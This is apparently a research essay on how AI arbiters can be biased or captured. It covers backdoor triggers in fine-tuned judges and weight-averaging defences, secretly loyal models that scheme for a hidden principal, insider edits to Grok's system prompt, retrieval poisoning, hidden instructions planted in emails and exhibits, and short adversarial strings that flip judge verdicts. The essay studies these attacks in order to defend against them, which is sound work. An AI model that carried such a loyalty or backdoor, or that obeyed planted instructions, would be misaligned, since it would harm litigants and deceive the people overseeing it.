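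The trigger would also have to change, probably to a party's name, because an opponent might ask about a meaningless word in an exhibit. Tong and colleagues didn't test names, but the web-poisoning experiments with file paths suggest that a natural trigger can work.

An award also has to give reasons, and a human arbitrator reads them before signing. This is a real safeguard against a judge that gives 4.9 to work worth 1.5, but a weaker one in a dispute where there are respectable reasons for either result. BadJudge offers some evidence, because its judge wrote feedback with every score. The researchers asked a much larger model to flag feedback that contradicted the score. It flagged 26% of the cases with the rare word and 78% of the clean ones, so the check was useless. They didn't test human readers. A briber would want to know how many close cases a poisoned judge would change the result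 of, but nobody has measured that.

### Averaging the weights

Tong and colleagues also tested defences. Tools that search the input for suspicious words either missed the trigger or raised too many false alarms. One caught 94% of the poisoned inputs but also flagged 83% of the clean ones. Showing the judge five well-reasoned examples before each case barely helped, and its average score for the attacker's answers stayed at 4.65. More fine-tuning on clean data lowered the score to 2.79, but this requires data the operator can trust.

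Their preferred defence is to average the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

Averaging the weights of the judge that gives scores with those of the judge that picks winners cut the attacker's average score from 4.90 to 1.62. No answer received a 5, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 53.8%. It isn't clear why the defence worked so well, because both models were poisoned. The usual explanation is that averaging halves the weight change that produces the backdoor, but that applies when only one of the models has it.

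Averaging worked less well when the judge had to choose between two answers. The averaged judge still chose the attacker's 58.8% of the time, against 22.5% before the attack. Averaging also did not reduce the one-point gain from web access (2.33 without the defence, 2.38 with it). The headline claim that it brings attack success to near zero holds for scoring, but not for choosing between answers, which is mostly what an arbiter has to do.

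Later work supports averaging only when it covers more models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, tested averaging against a backdoor designed with merging in mind, compromising only one of the averaged models. The attack still succeeded 92% of the time with two models and 88% with three, but only 17% with four, 4% with five and never with six or seven. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) also warns that an attacker can backdoor a merged model by contributing a single component, and finds few defences designed for that situation.

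Averaging six models would be demanding for an arbitration provider. The models would have to share a base but be tuned on six separate sets of examples, because six models tuned on the same 1,500 awards would all learn from the same 15 poisoned ones. The operator would also need the weights, which customers of commercial fine-tuning services normally don't receive, so only the developer could average models built on a closed base.

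### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty serves a particular beneficiary, whereas the poisoned judge in BadJudge would have rewarded anybody who used the trigger word. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. In their research agenda, they add that somebody must have caused this intentionally. An arbiter that leans towards an insurer by accident is therefore biased rather than secretly loyal, and one whose operator announces the lean is openly loyal.

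The agenda places these loyalties on two scales. One is how broad the conditions are that activate the loyalty, from a single password to the model's own continuous judgment of whether an opportunity has come up. The other is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one fixed output to whatever would serve the principal best. For an arbiter, the four corners might look like this (the examples are invented):

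| | The action is fixed | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow condition** | A code word in a filing produces a win for that party | A code word makes the model look for the most believable grounds on which that party could win |
| **Broad condition** | In every case, the model demands extra proof from anyone claiming against a certain insurer | In every case, the model looks for ways to help that insurer, and does nothing where it might get caught |

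An ordinary backdoor belongs in the top-left corner because the attacker chooses both the trigger and the resulting behavior in advance. Further down and to the right, the attacker trains the model to pursue an aim without specifying when or how to act on it.

Different buyers would want different kinds of tampering. A middleman who sells verdicts to many parties needs a backdoor with a code word to sell, and would have no use for a model with a standing loyalty to one insurer. The insurer would prefer the loyal model because the loyalty would apply in more cases. Replacing the parties' names would defeat a backdoor triggered by a name, but a loyal model could still recognise the insurer from the wording of its policies. It might also favour the insurer's interests in disputes the insurer never foresaw, such as one between two other parties over a clause the insurer uses everywhere.

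*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* warns that training can teach a model something broader than the attacker intended. It cites an experiment in which models trained only on insecure computer code endorsed violence in unrelated conversations. An arbiter trained to favour one insurer would be much easier to notice if it came to favour every large company. The essay adds that the loyalties planted in recent experiments stayed within their intended limits, and it doesn't expect the problem of unintended effects to hold attackers back for long.

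In one of those experiments, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned open models at three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to favour a principal under specific conditions. Black-box audits mostly missed the loyalty. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned samples, unlike the filters in the Phantom Transfer tests, so the value of checking the data seems to depend on the attack. These loyalties were narrow, and according to the agenda, it is an open question whether anyone can build broad ones with current methods.

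Banerjee and Aarne worry least about plain ideological bias, because standard evaluations find it easily. They think simple backdoors are already feasible. They consider the most serious threat to be a secretly loyal model that schemes for its principal without any trigger. In June 2026 they judged that models still lacked the awareness and independence to do this, but they expected that to change soon.

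For an arbiter, that order looks doubtful. The parties and their arguments are already in front of the model, so it can favour one side just by reading its evidence a little more generously, without scheming or looking for an opening. Plain bias is easy to find only when somebody has written a test for it. Evaluations cover political slant, but no standard one checks whether a model favours a particular regional insurer, and a tilt of 1% would be hidden by the normal variation in that insurer's results.

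### The argument for treating it as a separate problem

Kwon and colleagues argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might restrain a loyalty that a developer admits to, but a hidden loyalty is designed to escape all three, so the defence against it has to be technical. They think such a defence is achievable because a secret loyalty has a beneficiary. An investigator can ask whether a model treats one company better than similar ones, which is far more specific than asking whether anything is wrong with the model.

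The paper's example from a deployed system is weak support. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that explanation is right, the case shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without telling its users, but it doesn't meet the agenda's requirement of intent.

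The LessWrong essay gives reasons to distinguish hidden loyalties from hidden goals that arise by accident, despite the objection that researchers have worried about hidden goals for years and a new name adds little. Accidental goals probably come from difficulties every developer shares, so several companies' models could have the same fault. A loyalty has to be planted, so a rival's model is unlikely to have the same one. Catching the culprit also helps, since a dismissed engineer can't easily try again, while an accidental flaw may return in the next training run. The distinction is clearly useful for thinking about bribery, because nobody pays for an accidental goal and there is nobody to deter.

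Loyalty here is defined only by whose interests a model's outputs serve, so a model can be loyal in this sense without existing continuously from one conversation to the next. An arbiter that starts afresh with every case still uses the same weights, and a loyalty trained into them carries over. A commenter on the essay doubts that "loyalty" means anything for a language model without that continuity, which is a fair complaint about the word.

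The objection that matters most in practice, raised in a comment on the agenda, is that research like this also helps attackers. A co-author replied that defenders need prototypes to practise on, and that researchers could build them and publish what they learn without describing how they made them. That seems a sensible compromise, but an arbitration provider that wanted to test its own safeguards would have to get a prototype from one of the few groups that know how to build one, or work out the method itself.

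## Control of the system prompt and of later updates

Someone who can edit the system prompt can bias the arbiter by adding a sentence, without the poisoned examples, computing time and some luck that it takes to plant a loyalty through fine-tuning. The sentence applies from the next case, and deleting it afterwards returns the arbiter to its previous state. The operator's staff and contractors have this access. The developer can also change the underlying model while the prompt stays the same. Parties normally can't see either kind of change.

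### What the operator settles in the prompt

The operator has to use the system prompt to settle questions that the parties' filings leave open, such as who has to prove what, what standard of proof applies, and whether a signed contract outranks a later email. The operator also has to specify whether, if neither side kept a record of a phone call, the model should treat the call as unproven or accept the more detailed account.

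Each answer helps somebody. Insurers usually keep better records than policyholders, so an instruction to prefer documents made at the time helps insurers without naming them, and many lawyers would defend it. Other instructions about sources are harder to defend. Fortune (2025) reported that a July 2025 change to Grok's system prompt added an instruction to assume that some media information was biased, and users accused the chatbot of tilting to the right. The equivalent in a building dispute might be an instruction to assume that surveyors hired by homeowners exaggerate.

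### One reworded sentence

Suppose the prompt of an arbiter for building disputes contains the sentence "The claimant must show that its account is more likely true than not." Somebody changes it to "The claimant must show by clear evidence that its account is true." To see what this does, imagine that the model reads the file, estimates a probability $q$ that the claimant's account is true, and allows the claim when

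$$q > t.$$

The original wording sets the threshold $t$ at 0.50. Suppose the new wording amounts to 0.60. (All figures in this example are invented.)

| The homeowner's evidence | $q$ | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, an independent survey and an email in which the builder admits the fault | 0.95 | Wins | Wins |
| Photographs and a survey that the builder disputes | 0.70 | Wins | Wins |
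| Undated photographs | 0.57 | Wins | Loses |
| Only the homeowner's word | 0.45 | Loses | Loses |
| A certificate, signed by the homeowner, that the work was satisfactory | 0.10 | Loses | Loses |

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, of which 800 are clear and 200 are spread evenly between $q=0.35$ and $q=0.65$. The new sentence changes the result in about 67 cases, always in the builder's favour. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to just 0.515 would produce the 1% tilt that was worth $5 million a year in the earlier example. An operator who tested the new prompt on clear cases would see no difference.

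A real model doesn't store a threshold, so the effect of a wording has to be measured. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong, given the correct answers. They compared three prompts, ranging from a bare instruction to a long prompt with detailed rules, a reasoning procedure and examples. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly changed with the prompt, but the kind of mistake did. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of a judge's mistakes under the bare prompt and 52.4% under the long one, and nine of the ten models became stricter. An operator who checked only accuracy would have missed this shift.

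Changing the prompt flipped 2.5% of all verdicts and 17.5% of the verdicts on 47 ambiguous answers. This looks like the pattern in the example, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. An answer counted as ambiguous if the judges disagreed about it, so these answers were bound to have more flips. Changing only how long the models reasoned flipped 13.5% of the verdicts on these answers, and that effect was not statistically significant, so much of the 17.5% may be noise. The evidence for the shift towards strictness is stronger.

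The prompts in that study differed greatly in length. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts that both asked for an impartial judge, one of them with step-by-step instructions. Switching prompts reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons, and the judges became less consistent mainly on questions that were already borderline. Twenty comparisons is a small sample, but nobody reading the two prompts would have guessed that they would lead to different verdicts.

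### The two Grok incidents of 2025

In two public cases, an edited prompt changed Grok's answers about particular people or subjects. Grok was a kind of informal arbiter at the time. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how users of the social network X had been asking it to referee their arguments.

In February 2025, users discovered that an instruction in Grok's system prompt made it disregard sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and, it said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote that the employee had thought the edit would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. If so, one employee was able to change what a widely used chatbot told the public about the company's owner.

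At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI called the edit unauthorized and admitted that it had bypassed the company's code review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI did not disclose what happened to the people involved. Platformer points out that Musk often shares claims of this kind, but nobody has shown who made the edit.

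The edit may also have had unintended effects. The next day, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives had affected Grok's answers on another subject. The text of that instruction came from Grok, whose accounts of its own prompt are unreliable. Still, a broad instruction is easier to notice than a narrow one, because it is likely to have side effects.

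xAI promised three remedies. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### How xAI's remedies have held up

The New York Times used system prompts that xAI had published to test how updates changed Grok's answers. It put 41 political questions to the chatbot under successive prompts, in effect recreating older versions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, 2025, updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third.

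But the public record had gaps. After Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt line that told the model not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so readers could not be sure that the published prompt was the one in use. The replies also came two months after xAI promised the monitoring team. Such a team can shorten an incident, but it sees an answer only after the model has given it.

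Review against unauthorized edits also can't stop the owner from authorizing a bad one. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reported that the answer changed to low fertility rates, which matched his own view. Requiring several people to approve each change would have helped only if some of them did not work for him.

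xAI has also dropped a safeguard on another product without notice. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found that the company's machine-written encyclopedia had stopped reviewing edits. They published this in August, about four months after it happened.

Even so, xAI discloses more than most developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that only two of eight developers, xAI and Anthropic, published system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's disclosures cover its own apps but not the service through which other companies build on its models. An operator such as the AAA writes its own prompt, so a developer's openness reveals little about an arbiter. The AAA would have to publish its own instructions, and it might hesitate because parties could then tailor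 their filings to them.

### An edit that affects one litigant

Users noticed both Grok edits because Grok answers in public, and the May edit interrupted conversations about baseball. Suppose instead that someone adds an instruction to an arbiter's prompt that applies only when one named insurer is a party. Each opponent would see one unfavourable award, usually in private proceedings, and have nothing to compare it with. The insurer's win rate wouldn't reveal the edit either, because luck alone can add a few wins to a year's total.

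The human arbitrator might notice a draft that asked for strangely strict proof, but not one that asked for proof some arbitrators would want anyway. Swapping the parties' names would expose the edit only if the tester thought to try that insurer. Reading the prompt is the surest way to find the edit, but it fails if the insider restores the original wording once the model has produced the draft. The May edit lasted only hours, but that is long enough to draft an award. Once the wording was restored, the only evidence would be a log that the insider couldn't alter, ideally one that ties each award to a digital fingerprint of the exact prompt used to draft it.

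### How much an edited prompt adds

A party can try to manipulate an arbiter through its own filings without bribing anyone, so access to the system prompt is worth paying for only if it achieves more. Maloyan and Namiot (2025) compared the two routes in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They tried four kinds of attack on five models, which judged chatbot answers, search results and code. They counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed which answer won.

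Attacks through the judge's instructions succeeded 47.2% to 68.5% of the time, depending on the kind of attack, and attacks through the judged text succeeded 35.7% to 53.2% of the time. Every kind of attack succeeded more often through the instructions, by 11 to 16 percentage points. The strongest models tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, resisted better than the three small open models, and both are long out of date, so these success rates probably don't carry over to a current arbiter.

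The comparison also understates what a bribed employee could do. Maloyan and Namiot used text designed to override a judge's task, such as a blunt command to give a certain score. A person who controls the prompt doesn't need to override the task because they write it. They can change the burden of proof and rely on the model to follow its instructions, which current models do well.

The prompt also affects how easily the parties can manipulate the arbiter. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test system called RobustJudge and uses it to compare three widely used prompt templates on four small open models. The judges had to choose between a reference translation and one that contained manipulative text. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they failed to choose the reference, averaged over three attacks.

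| Judge | Vanilla template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 1.1% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

The measure counts every failure to choose the reference, so some of these failures will be ordinary mistakes. Even so, changing the template alone shifted Llama's failure rate by about 40 points. Under one attack, Mistral's failure rate was 37.5% with the Vanilla template and 96.25% with Arena-Hard.

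An insider could therefore help a party without writing anything suspicious. They would choose a respected, published template that leaves this particular model open to manipulation, and the party would put the manipulation in its filings. Anyone who questioned the choice would find that many others use the same template. Arena-Hard was also the safest of the three templates for Llama and the most dangerous for Mistral, so an operator who carefully tested a prompt with one model can lose its protection when the model changes, even if the prompt stays the same.

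### Changes outside the prompt

In April 2025, tests found that Grok still gave softened answers about Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its outputs. Anthropic has publicly demonstrated another way to change a model's behavior without using the system prompt. It amplified the parts of its Claude model that represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then steered almost every conversation to the bridge.

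The most visible kind of update is a new model version. In the Wolters Kluwer experiment, a new version changed 11 rulings and moved ten of them towards the platform. If each change had been a coin toss, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the newer version does seem to have been stricter with consumers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the model mattered more than changing the prompt. Changing the model flipped 4.1% of all verdicts and 36.5% of the ambiguous ones. On answers where nearly all judges agreed, some models made a few mistakes, always by being too strict, while Gemini 3.7 Flash made a few by being too lenient and none by being too strict. (Another Google model had written the answers, so Gemini may have been favouring its own family. If so, a party might gain by drafting its brief with a model from the arbiter's developer.) An operator can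 therefore choose a stricter or more lenient judge and truthfully say that it picked one of several equally accurate models.

A developer can also change a model without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in what Platformer describes as a silent, behind-the-scenes change. Users found that the model had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew the update. It's hard to predict which side a flattering arbiter would favour, since both parties address it. A simulator given only one side's case would probably overestimate that side's chances, and a drafting assistant might agree too readily with the arbitrator's first impression.

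A product name reveals even less than a model name. In October 2026, Musk announced that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Without the announcement, users could not have learned of the change from the product's name. Li, Xu and colleagues tested a commercial judging service from Alibaba and found no version identifiers for its models and no details of its prompts. A customer who got different scores in June and July could not have told whether Alibaba had changed the service.

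Whoever sets an AI arbiter's safety filters helps decide which evidence the model reads. This influence is easy to overlook because the filters seem unrelated to the merits. An operator might add one to stop manipulative filings from reaching the model, but it can also block harmless ones. In the RobustJudge tests, a filter that rejected text with unusual word patterns accepted only 43% of harmless inputs, and a language model acting as the filter accepted 67%. Those tests used translations, and a filter for legal exhibits could do better. Still, a filter might reject a homeowner's badly scanned letters and accept an insurer's standard forms.

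Retraining an arbiter on its own past awards can make a temporary edit permanent. Suppose an edited prompt tilts awards towards insurers by $d$ percentage points. The operator later retrains the model on a set in which a share $s$ of the awards came from the arbiter and the rest from unbiased human arbitrators. If the model copies whatever tilt it finds, the tilt in its weights after each round is

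$$w_{n+1} = s\,(w_n + d), \qquad w_0 = 0.$$

With $d=3$ and $s=0.8$, both invented, the weights contain a tilt of 2.4 points after one round and 4.3 after two. If the operator then found and deleted the edit, the arbiter would still favour insurers by 4.3 points, more than the edit itself added. The tilt would be smaller if human arbitrators corrected the drafts before signing them, or if the model copied imperfectly. The safest course is to leave the arbiter's own awards out of its training data, although they will be the most plentiful and the cheapest to collect.

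### Freezing the arbiter or repairing it

An operator can prevent all of these changes by freezing the model, the prompt and the filters, roughly as Hall proposes for prediction markets. If nobody can alter the arbiter after betting opens, bribing an engineer during the bet achieves nothing. Freezing them suits a market that closes in a few weeks.

An arbitration provider has to operate for years, and a frozen arbiter gets worse in some respects over that time. Li, Xu and colleagues improved the Arena-Hard template by changing one part at a time and keeping whatever resisted attack best. This cut Mistral's failure rate under the worst attack from 96.25% to 14.17%. An operator who had already frozen the original template would have had to leave the weakness in place, and every party that learned of it could have exploited it. A model's knowledge also goes out of date. Platformer cites a reviewer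 who found many "hotfixes" in Claude's 17,000-word system prompt, including one that told the model Trump was president, because its training data ended before he took office. An arbiter would need the same kind of fix whenever a legislature amended a relevant statute.

Operators can't always keep a model frozen, either. Developers retire old models, sometimes without notice, and a government can force one off the market. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines can keep using it after the developer retires it, but has to do the repairs itself.

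But each repair also gives someone a chance to capture the arbiter. A genuine hotfix and the May edit to Grok look alike from outside, because in both cases somebody adds a few lines to a prompt and they take effect at once. Urgent repairs are especially risky because people under pressure skip reviews.

Running the old and new versions on the same past cases reveals a tilt much faster than watching a company's win rate. Suppose ordinary variation changes 2% of rulings, split evenly between the two directions, and an update shifts another 1% toward one side. The 2% is about what Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw when they altered only the reasoning effort. On 2,000 cases, the operator would expect about 40 changes in one direction and 20 in the other, which chance alone would rarely produce. On 1,000 cases, the split would be about 20 to 10, which is suggestive but not convincing. The comparison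 won't catch an instruction aimed at a single litigant unless that litigant appears in the test cases.

A reasonable compromise is to freeze the arbiter for each case rather than permanently. The version in use when a claimant files stays in place until the award, and repairs apply only to later filings. A briber can't have the arbiter altered after a claim is filed, though an insurer that expects hundreds of claims next year can still pay for a change in advance. If the operator discovers a serious flaw while cases are pending, it can avoid a hurried patch by having human arbitrators decide those cases without an AI draft. But a party that expects to lose would then have a reason to report flaws, so the operator would need someone independent to judge whether a reported flaw is real.

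## Retrieved sources and filed documents

A party that can't tamper with an arbiter's weights or prompt can still influence what the arbiter reads. Each side writes its own filings, and the arbiter may also fetch documents written by strangers. Freezing the model and prompt for each case doesn't prevent this, because most of the documents arrive afterward.

### How an arbiter finds its sources

Retrieval relies on an encoder, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The operator runs the encoder over every passage in a collection in advance. When a question comes up, such as how strong the wind was on the night a roof blew off, the software encodes the question too and gives each passage a score:

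$$S(Q,T_i)=f_Q(Q)\cdot f_T(T_i).$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $T_i$ is a passage, and $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The software gives the model the $k$ highest-scoring passages, often five. The score reflects subject and wording but not truth, so a false weather report for the right night will usually outrank a true one for the wrong night.

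In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions that a planted document must meet. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for this technique.) The document must score high enough to be among the $k$ passages, and it must lead the model that reads it to give the answer the attacker wants.

In the main tests, the attacker could add five short texts per question to collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, but couldn't query the model or the encoder, or see what was already in the collection. For each collection, the researchers took 100 factual questions and chose a wrong answer to each. Google's PaLM 2 gave that wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. To be this effective, the texts had to be both likely to be retrieved and misleading. On the first collection, texts designed only to be retrieved reached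 the model every time but changed only 3% of the answers. Texts designed only to mislead changed 69%, rather than 97%, because about half of them never reached the model.

PaLM 2 is long out of date, and most of the questions were trivia, such as the release date of a phone. But the researchers also tried a task closer to judging, deciding whether sources supported or refuted a claim, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. The planted texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions, so a general accuracy test would not have revealed them.

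Retrieving more passages gives only limited protection. When the model was given 50 passages, about five of them false, it still gave the attacker's answer to 41% of the questions from one collection. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. An attacker who has poisoned the ranking program, as in the BadJudge experiments, can meet the first condition with little difficulty.

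Legal sources may be a particular weakness. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta et al., 2026) found that medical models reliably benefited from verified sources, while legal models struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones. The legal models tended to accept false information that looked authoritative, even when it conflicted with their training, and superficial formatting also affected them. Larger models were worse in this respect. A better model therefore won't necessarily catch a false precedent, though ordinary software can check whether a cited case exists.

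An arbiter might also use retrieval to search the exhibits in a large case, and then a party could benefit from keeping a document out of the top $k$ results. Suppose a builder in a dispute with a homeowner has to disclose a letter that admits a fault in the roof. If the builder also files hundreds of routine letters about the same roof, the admission may rank sixth when the model reads only five. Lawyers have long buried documents this way, but an opponent who finds the letter can show it to the judge. The homeowner can do the same here by quoting the letter in their main filing, provided the model always reads that filing in full.

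### The map of Myrnohrad

Hall's example of an edited map appears to come from November 2025, when a false entry seems to have settled a bet on the war in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, publishes an interactive map of the front lines, and the prediction market Polymarket relied on it to decide whether Russia had captured particular towns. One bet was on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month.

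The institute has confirmed only part of the story. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), issued on November 17, it acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map on the night of November 15–16, Eastern time. Staff removed the edit before the next day's work began, and the institute apologised. The statement doesn't mention Myrnohrad, betting or any employee.

The remaining details come from press reports. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a false Russian advance on the town, which disappeared after the bet was settled. It dates the edit to just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, early morning in Washington and well before the night the institute named.

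Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* adds that some bettors stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, or $99,000 on a $300 stake. It reports that users put a total of $1.3 million into the market. On November 18, the institute removed the name of one of its map researchers from its website. An unnamed source said the institute had fired the person, but the institute didn't confirm this. The article names no winning bettor and gives no evidence that anybody paid for the edit, so the edit could have resulted from a bribe, an insider's private bet or something else.

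Whatever the motive, nobody had to corrupt the people or software that settled the bet. Replacing Polymarket's token-holder votes with a language model, as Hall proposes, would not have helped if the model had relied on the same map.

Polymarket's contracts named a second map, but according to CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk*, it was a backup for use if the institute's map became unavailable. Such a backup protects against an outage, but not against a false entry on a map that is still online. Comparing maps might have worked better. Responsible Statecraft describes an earlier complaint about a railway in the city of Kupiansk, which the institute's map showed in Russian hands shortly before another bet was settled. Two rival maps showed no such advance. That may have been an honest disagreement, since front lines are hard to establish. Requiring the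 maps to agree would also delay many honest results.

The institute never agreed to settle bets, and it told 404 Media that it strongly disapproved of the practice. An organisation that has not agreed to act as a judge has little reason to adopt a judge's safeguards, such as a ban on staff having a stake in the outcome. Its staff can also come under pressure. Orato's *Prediction markets pay dividends on war & people's misery* (2026) describes how people threatened Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel in March 2026, after he reported that an Iranian missile had landed in an open field. Bets worth millions of dollars depended on the report, and the people threatening him demanded that he change it.

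Since the incident, the institute has marked its map as provisional while staff are editing it and as final when they finish. A contract that counted only the final version would probably have defeated the November edit, which was gone before the day's work began. Such a contract wouldn't stop an insider who could also mark the map as final.

### Text written for the machine

Some companies already write text intended to influence AI systems without users noticing. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct hidden instructions from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. The companies had attached the instructions to buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". When a user clicked one, the assistant was asked for a summary and also told to remember the company as a trusted source. All of the companies were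 real businesses rather than criminal groups, and free tools made such buttons easy to add. However, Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked. Their effect varied between assistants, and several previously reported tricks no longer worked.

An arbiter that starts afresh with every case keeps no memory that such an instruction could alter. But a human arbitrator who drafts awards with an ordinary AI assistant might have clicked one of these buttons months earlier. The stored instruction could then affect a case without appearing in the record, so neither party would know to object.

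Microsoft also warns of instructions hidden in documents and emails. An exhibit might contain text that a person wouldn't see on the page but that software would extract and pass to the model. A simple precaution is to give each party the exact text that the model will receive from the other side's exhibits. Any hidden instruction would then be visible to the party with the most reason to look for it. The operator could also have the model read an image of each page, which removes invisible text but not tiny print.

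Other manipulative text doesn't look like an instruction at all. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for short strings that would make an AI judge accept a wrong answer. Most of their tests used mathematics. The judge read a problem, a proposed answer and the correct answer, and replied "Yes" or "No". Its verdict depended on the sign of one number,

$$F=z_{\text{No}}-z_{\text{Yes}},$$

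where each $z$ is the score the model gives to that word before replying. If $F$ is above zero, the verdict is "No". The researchers had copies of six open models and could see $F$ for any input. They found strings of up to seven tokens that pushed it below zero, many of which looked like ordinary text.

In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, these strings reversed more than 90% of the judge's correct "No" verdicts. That figure overstates the danger to an arbiter because it counts a verdict as reversed if any string from a large pool succeeded (936 strings in one case), and because the string replaced the entire answer. A litigant files one version of a brief and won't replace its whole case with one of these strings. A typical string on its own reversed about 30% of the verdicts. When the researchers kept the wrong answer and added a string to it, they reversed 58.1% of verdicts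 on one specialised judge, 27.5% on a small Llama model, at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma models, and none on two other specialised judges.

An arbiter that writes several pages of reasons before deciding is probably harder to manipulate with one short string. But an operator might build an arbiter out of many small yes-or-no checks, such as whether an exhibit proves delivery, and each check would resemble the judges in these tests. Keeping the weights secret would give only partial protection. Strings that Li and colleagues found using a 3-billion-parameter model also worked on a 70-billion-parameter scoring model, raising the share of bad answers that got high marks from 37.7% to 80.9%.

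Defences had mixed results. Discarding strings that contained odd symbols or words such as "answer" cut the success rate on one judge from 30.4% to 1.4%, but on another only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also worked on that judge. Retraining the first judge on a varied selection of the strings reduced its rate to 10%, even for strings outside the selection. Retraining it on a random selection from the same pool did not help, so an operator would need both plenty of examples and knowledge of what kinds of strings exist.

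### What a better advocate buys

A party can also win openly, by arguing better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much better arguments help before an AI judge. They chose 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then decided cases after reading the facts and one argument from each side.

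The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. For two advocates who win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of $n$ contests, they defined persuadability as

$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n},$$

which is 0 if the two win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. The large commercial models, which are the likeliest to serve as arbiters, were less persuadable than most. Before them, the stronger advocate won about 60% to 63% on average and 66% to 79% in the most uneven pairings.

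In The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), Suttle says that a judge has to be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in hearing the parties, but shouldn't be swayed by an especially skilled advocate. Legal Futures' headline, *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, goes a little too far in suggesting that the models fail this standard. No human judges decided the same cases on the same arguments, so the study can't show that people would have done better. The researchers also chose cases in which either result was defensible, and argument should matter less in an ordinary caseload.

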